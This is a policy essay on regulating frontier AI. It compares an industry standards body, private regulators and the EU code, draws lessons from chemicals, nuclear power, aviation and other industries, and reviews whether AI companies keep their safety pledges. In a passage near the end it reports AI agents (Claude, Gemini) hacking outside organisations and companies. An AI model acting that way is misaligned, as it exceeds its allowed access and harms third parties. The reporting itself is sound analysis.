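Thomas would have Congress turn an existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, into the regulator. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to it. A company whose model scored high on the forum's biology benchmark would have to run further tests and submit the results. If they were inadequate, the forum could demand better safeguards or block the release. If the company released the model anyway, the forum could suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. The supervising agency's power to sue matters because the forum's members might not want to punish one of their own. Amodei's proposal would instead give a government agency the power to block releases from the start.

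Under Google's plan, a company would declare before releasing a substantially new model that it had followed its own safety framework and had used appropriate tests and safeguards. An auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. If the framework permitted the model's results on the biology test, the company could release the model and still pass the audit. The company could also correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the regulator confidentially.

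Google expects to move to audits of the models themselves once agreed standards exist. Its paper gives the regulator a role in verifying companies' precautions before a model is released, but no explicit power to block the release. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as voluntary. Hassabis, who runs Google's main AI laboratory, called for a compulsory pass mark less than three weeks later.

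OpenAI proposes making testing by CAISI compulsory once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could still release the model. OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper". The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that this avoids giving one government office the power of a censor, but considers the arrangement weakest for irreversible catastrophes.

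OpenAI also wants the law to set a deadline for CAISI's tests. If the law allowed four weeks and the biology tests took six, the developer could release the model before they were finished. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Delays are likely because the centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

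The blueprint would override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress did that before CAISI had working tests, developers could face neither the state rules nor a functioning federal replacement.

### A standards body without a supervisor

For a time the White House seemed likely to create a regulator like FINRA. Eastland and Cook reported in July, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had complained about the government's improvised interventions over their models, and a permanent regulator was likely to give them more certainty.

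The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working together, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies, an approach he called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

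Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers are still unknown.

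Although the companies took FINRA as their model, they cannot copy its most important features on their own. Only a law can make rivals join, and nobody could overrule the new body for going easy on its founders unless a government agency supervised it. FINRA's members can also agree on standards without breaking antitrust law because Congress put the system into statute, and the new body would not have that protection.

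### Private regulators that compete

FINRA has no competitors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead propose that the government license several private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. In these "regulatory markets", the government would set the required result and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it. One might employ biologists to try to get dangerous advice out of a model, while another might use software to monitor the model's users. If both achieved the required result, AI companies could choose the cheaper one, which would give the regulators a reason to invent better methods.

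Companies that can choose their private regulator could pick a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking regulators' results and withdrawing the licences of those that fall short. Private verifiers can lose their licences for the same reason under the FRONTIER Act.

A government can check regulators' results fairly easily when accidents are common. With driverless cars, for example, it can count crashes and compare one regulator's clients with another's. Catastrophes are so rare that there is almost nothing to count. Suppose the government allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, and a careless regulator lets the chance rise to 1 in 1,000. There is still a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, so the regulator will probably look as good as a careful one.

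The government would therefore have to test the models itself to check whether the private regulators were doing their job. Thomas objects that this would duplicate the regulators' work. Thomas would prefer a single industry body that sets the procedures companies must follow, because it's easier to verify that a company ran a test than that its model is safe. But a company can follow every procedure and still miss a danger the procedures weren't designed to find. With so few frontier developers, some duplicate testing may be worthwhile.

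California's SB 813, which was pending when Thomas wrote in April 2026, would create a voluntary system of private checks on AI companies. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", and companies that passed their checks would get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas criticises the bill for giving AI companies no direct part in writing the standards and for letting careless developers stay out of the system.

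Protection from liability would also be least effective as a reward where the risks are worst, because a company that couldn't pay the damages anyway has little to gain from it. For smaller harms the protection could be valuable to companies, but victims would find it harder to get compensation.

Under a related proposal for "private governance", the government could withdraw its approval of a whole group of companies because of one member's failure, and every member would then lose its legal protection. This would give companies a reason to join a strict group and monitor each other. Thomas points out that this pressure weakens if groups can be very small, because each company then has few others watching it.

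### The European Code of Practice

The European Union already combines a binding law with rules that companies helped to shape. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting at the request of the Commission's AI Office. They decided what to write, and revised it over several rounds with comments from roughly a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

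Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must obey the AI Act either way. A developer that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while one that refuses has to prove compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under the code, the developer of the imagined model would decide in advance how much biological risk it considered acceptable, and explain why. It would test the model against that standard and normally send the AI Office a report by the time of release. It would not need permission to release the model, but the Commission could later order it to restrict or withdraw the model, and could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would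 be $900 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than a typical FINRA fine.

The European system therefore has stronger public authority behind it than Hassabis's voluntary stage, but a weaker check before release than his compulsory stage. Thomas notes that the AI Act also leaves detailed technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants.

### A dozen members who pay the bills

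An AI version of FINRA might have only a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical broker. If 12 companies split a $300 million budget equally, losing one would cut funding by $25 million, or about 8%. FINRA's budget averages less than $440,000 per member firm, so it risks little income by offending a typical member. Compulsory membership and fees would remove the threat to leave, but a company could still lobby the supervising agency or Congress.

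A small membership also affects the board. Thomas would give each company a seat and add independent directors, whom the agency would have to approve. With 12 members, the body would need at least 13 independent directors to match FINRA's outside majority. Thomas also wants strong protection for whistleblowers. He sees one advantage in a small membership, since the agency and the public could watch each company closely.

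In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) doubt that an independent board is enough. They compare industry funding to the fees credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose debt they rated, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that neutral funders pay for defining what "safe" means, AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, evaluate the models. The companies would commit their money for several years and guarantee access to their models, including those they use only internally. Today evaluators get access one release at a time, if the company agrees.

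FINRA's experience also doesn't show how to handle dangerous secrets, because its inspections do not turn up instructions for making weapons, as a good biology test might. A body with early access to every company's best models would also be a major target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a general rating, giving the company a fuller report and classifying the most dangerous details. That would protect the secrets, but outsiders would have to take much of the body's judgment on trust. Foreign governments may be especially reluctant to trust an American body funded by AI companies, so Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups.

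No one yet knows how to measure a frontier model's dangers reliably. Tests become too easy, their results are uncertain, and developers can change a model after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that the body certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and admit that its early findings are provisional. The difficulty of measurement also makes Hassabis's timetable less certain, because he would make the tests compulsory only after they had proved reliable. If that takes years, companies will remain free in the meantime to release models that fail them.

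## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Most plans for an AI standards body copy FINRA, which protects investors' money. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors, power grids, airliners and genetics laboratories can physically harm bystanders, so they are a closer comparison for the worst risks of AI.

### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours.

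The code set no targets. Members had to work on reducing their waste, for instance, but each decided how much to cut. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the code, but in the first decade it never did.

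King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the emissions reports that plants must file with the US government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and branch of the industry.

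Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the basic comparison, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the programme slowed members' improvement, and it gives no sign that the programme sped it up. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so without the comparison with non-members, members could have cited their own progress as evidence that the programme worked.

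Companies choose whether to join, which makes any such comparison difficult. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant studied. One was the situation of the company's other plants. In an example from an earlier draft of the study, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make joining cheaper for Dow, but it would not directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana.

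Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Their earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found an increase in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither paper found the reduction that the programme promised.

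The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more favourable result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more of them, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after allowing for the kind of company that joins, the economists estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. That estimate is uncertain, because it passes only a loose test of statistical significance and the reduction was just 0.66 accidents per 100 plants when they used another method. Fatal accidents showed no significant change.

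Both findings can be true because accidents also hurt the company, injuring its workers and raising its insurance and legal costs. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more careful. Reducing pollution often takes expensive new equipment, and because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, a company gained little by emitting less. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. That may have been enough to make companies take safety measures that were already profitable, but it did not make them spend heavily to protect outsiders. Similarly, AI companies would gain more from following a code on protecting their own trade secrets than one on preventing biological attacks.

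From 2005 the association required members to get certified by an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either, possibly because the auditors certified a company's management system and not its results. The White House accord could have the same weakness, since it relies on outside auditors but lets AI companies write the standards.

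### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter government standards and for the industry to police itself. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Plant owners had realised that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout takes from the political scientist Joseph Rees. A meltdown at the worst-run plant could turn voters and regulators against every plant, however well run. The backlash after Three Mile Island helped stop the American industry from expanding for three decades. Owners also had little to lose by helping each other, because government regulation limited competition between electric utilities.

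The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and several more preparing and reviewing their report. INPO matched industry salaries, which helped it avoid the shortage of experts common in government agencies.

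The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Bad grades also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer used them to set premiums.

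INPO had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ran its own inspections and could close a plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO told the commission about serious problems. According to Trout, it once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the commission.

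A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, which ended the disclosures. INPO also kept its grades secret from the public.

The evidence for INPO's effect is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, even though many people regard INPO as the best example of successful self-regulation. Nearly every nuclear company joined at once, which left no outsiders to compare them with, and the government tightened its own regulation in the same years. Nuclear plants became safer, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

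### Electricity

Utilities share a power grid, so one company's mistake can black out its neighbours. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, utilities formed the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). For decades its standards were voluntary, and it relied on peer pressure.

*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), by two lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, describes how that arrangement ended. In the 1990s the government opened electricity markets to more competition, and panels set up by NERC and the Energy Department concluded that voluntary rules would no longer be enough. By February 1999 NERC's board had approved a draft law that would make its standards compulsory, with a government agency in charge. Much of the industry supported it,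 but Congress did not pass it.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. "Either somebody broke the rules or we don't have the right rules in place," the president of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) told ENR, in *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*. Investigators found that companies had broken NERC's standards and that this had contributed directly to the blackout. Two years later Congress passed the legislation NERC had proposed almost word for word.

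NERC still drafts the standards, but FERC must approve them and can order changes. Companies that break the standards face fines. FERC approved the first 83 standards after the law passed. North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but such blackouts were always rare, so two decades without one is modest evidence that the new system works. The system can be slow. After a freeze in 2011 knocked out power plants in Texas, FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter. Compulsory cold-weather standards were still not in force in February 2021, when a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power.

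In an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, the policy analyst Christopher Covino proposed NERC as a model for AI. Utilities had an even stronger reason than AI companies to care about each other's mistakes, but it still took a disaster to pass the law on binding rules that their experts had requested years earlier.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration has long let aircraft manufacturers' engineers check designs on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough specialists itself. The oil spill commission praised this in 2011 as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. Aviation's record seemed to justify the praise, since major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by the early 1990s, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

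From 2009 Boeing chose and managed these engineers itself, under FAA supervision. They handled most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in development, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019 false sensor readings set off the software on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

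Congressional investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated engineers who replied reported undue pressure. The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each delegated engineer and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

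The FAA had used delegation through decades of falling accident rates, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. But they show that legal power is not enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it depended on Boeing for the information that would have given it a reason to refuse.

### Genetics

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. They left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda.

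The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scientists' conclusions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its federal research money, but private companies did not have to follow them.

Asilomar partly supports the claim that experts who act first can avoid bad rules. In the few years after the conference, members of Congress introduced several bills on genetic engineering, but none became law. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as the research proved less dangerous than biologists had feared.

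But acting first did not stop outsiders from intervening. When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to such work in July 1976 and appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of study, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February 1977 and applied them to companies as well as universities. Cambridge later became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology.

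The people the scientists had worried about therefore wrote a reasonable law, though they had the experts' guidelines to build on. The biologists also had less to lose than AI companies do. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975, and most of the biologists lost some months of research during the pause but no market share.

### Which conditions went with success

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King found that effective programmes usually have impartial checks, a way to revise the rules, and outside pressure to discipline members, such as the threat of regulation. Its five cases also suggest that self-regulation works better when an industry has few companies and each suffers when another fails.

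| Case | Few companies | One failure hurts all | Inspection | Public authority behind the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, to 2001 | No | Yes | Self-assessment | Not for the code itself | No cut in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Industry inspectors and the regulator | Yes | Safer plants, but no comparison group |
| Electricity, to 2003 | No | Yes | Mostly peer pressure | No | Broken rules contributed to a huge blackout |
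| Aviation | Yes | Partly | Largely the maker's own engineers | Yes, but dependent on Boeing | Long improvement, then two crashes |
| Genetics | No | Yes | Mostly local committees | Yes, for federally funded work | Feared disasters did not happen |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Yes | Partly | Auditors chosen by each company | In the EU, but barely in the US | Too early to tell |

Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Nuclear power had all of them, so its record cannot show whether self-regulation would have worked there without one. The cases are also famous, and other choices would give a different impression. From 2004, for example, large investment banks assessed their own risks under a voluntary government programme. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Jennifer Nash,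 who surveyed trade associations' environmental codes, found that the codes appear in industries the public already distrusts. Those industries are under pressure to improve anyway, so it is easy to give a code too much credit for their improvement.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so they are easier to inspect and there is less risk that one of them will make an honest mistake. Trout points out that even well-meaning developers can cause a disaster if each decides alone whether a model is safe, because only one has to be wrong. If 12 developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 46%.

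AI companies compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. *The spill report*, in Oil & Gas Journal, doubted that oil companies could simply copy INPO, partly because they had trade secrets to protect and antitrust law to worry about. Both problems apply to AI. INPO borrowed inspectors from other companies' plants, but Anthropic would hardly want an OpenAI engineer examining its unreleased models. An AI body would need more inspectors on its permanent staff, and would have to pay them enough to turn down jobs at the companies they inspect.

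It is less clear that an accident at one AI company would hurt the others. Trout expects a catastrophe to hurt all of them, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear company. But after a smaller failure, customers can switch to a rival, so an AI company may gain business from a competitor's accident, which a nuclear utility could not expect.

The body that inspects AI companies would also have to stay out of their lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while campaigning against regulation that would cost its members money. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government then copied many of those standards into its own rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all lobby Congress, could create the same conflict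 of interest if they control their planned standards authority.

Public authority is the weakest condition in the United States. Apart from export controls, the federal government has no power over AI developers comparable to the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, about ten times what CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, gets in a year. The European Commission has the kind of power that backed INPO, but it will need enough experts of its own to avoid depending on developers as the FAA depended on Boeing.

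## Whether AI companies keep voluntary safety commitments

Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care did not cut pollution faster than those that stayed out. AI companies have made their own public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have had time to check some of them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to look for dangerous abilities in their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws.

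*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The team looked for answers in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

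The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Thomas would turn into a regulator. That does not prove that membership made them keep their promises, because some promises, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for signatories that mostly use other companies' models.

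Scores also varied between commitments. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average for rewarding reports of flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but many companies got those points automatically because they generated neither. Among the eight companies that generated images or audio, the average was 84%.

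A zero means Wang and colleagues found no published evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The documents also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have acted anyway.

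Company documents also leave out whatever the company has not noticed or has chosen not to disclose. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies months earlier, but only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

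### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. The law firm Freshfields notes that the companies also agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

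Many missed the deadline or published less than they had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had failed on at least one part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR later counted twelve companies with published policies. An undated list on METR's page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories without a published policy, including Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on a user's device.

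Anyone can check whether a company has published the safety framework it promised, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

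Schaffelder and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company could score 54% just by copying the best practice its peers already use on each point, so the field's immaturity explains only part of the low scores. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Another weakness is that the main Seoul promise lets each company set its own limit for intolerable risk and judge whether its model exceeds it.

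### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and an optional survey of the companies. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in three of the areas. "Existential safety" covers preparation for threats to human survival, such as loss of control.

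| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

These grades measure how well companies meet the experts' idea of responsible conduct, not whether they keep their own promises. A company could therefore fail despite keeping a weak promise, or score higher than its rivals after breaking an ambitious one. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

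The experts reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The same four companies had also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the report as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

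### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can keep many of the White House commitments with little sacrifice. A company that keeps a promise to stop training could lose its place among the leaders, so that promise is a better test of whether companies keep voluntary commitments under pressure.

Anthropic made a voluntary safety commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

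Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it did so because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

That argument is reasonable but incomplete. If a careful company pauses and its rivals do not, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the careful one will have less influence over the industry's development. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so its promise to pause made sense only if it expected never to need to, or expected other companies or governments to adopt similar rules in time. It withdrew the promise when neither did enough.

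Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains other commitments, including regular risk reports, outside review of them and a published plan for improving safety. Anthropic (2026) said the revision would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Those commitments could help outsiders see a danger, but they do not oblige the company to stop.

Mowshowitz found no rule in the new text that would block a release, and concluded that Anthropic commits to holding back only if it is in the lead. If its competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic plans to at least match those safeguards. A leader can wait for a while without falling behind, so the new promise applies mainly when a delay would do Anthropic little competitive harm.

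Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, because Anthropic announced and explained its policy change, whereas a company that quietly ignored its policy would have left outsiders believing the promise still applied. Still, a promise to stop at a dangerous point does little to protect the public if the company can withdraw it as that point approaches.

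The policy has continued to change. By 8 July Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

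Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is therefore narrower than a right to copy any careless competitor, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met most of the conditions.

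One argument for the clause is that if a model that helps people make weapons is already freely available, keeping a similar model behind strict safeguards may prevent little harm while heavily burdening its users. But a second dangerous model can still add to the danger, for example by being easier to use or failing in different ways.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 2. OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and still be more protective. If every company had the same clause, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for the others. Anthropic's version depends on its position in the race and OpenAI's depends on what a rival has released, but both companies promise less when their competitors are careless. Economic models of AI races suggest that restraint by a leading company would matter a great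 deal in that situation.

### Delays that nobody required

Anthropic has also made sacrifices that no law required. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches. An unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

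Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is evidence against the view that AI companies never put safety ahead of business. It is also consistent with the company's revised policy, because Anthropic was ahead at the time and could wait without falling behind. The decision doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were trailing its competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training after the hacking incidents of July, Anthropic for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards. Adler called the pauses a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

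On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

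As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Safety and security research is exempt.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The 14-day wait is also hard to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as capabilities and which counts as safety. An outside evaluator could check those decisions, but the newsletter found no plan in Amodei's essay for anyone to verify the wait or publish a record of it.

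Anthropic's stock market prospectus gives some independent reason to believe that the company moved the date. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches, which regards the announcement largely as marketing, accepts that something probably moved.

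The delay may still have little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, probably with international cooperation. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the group's forecasting model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In that forecast, researchers keep working during the wait with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the one being held back.

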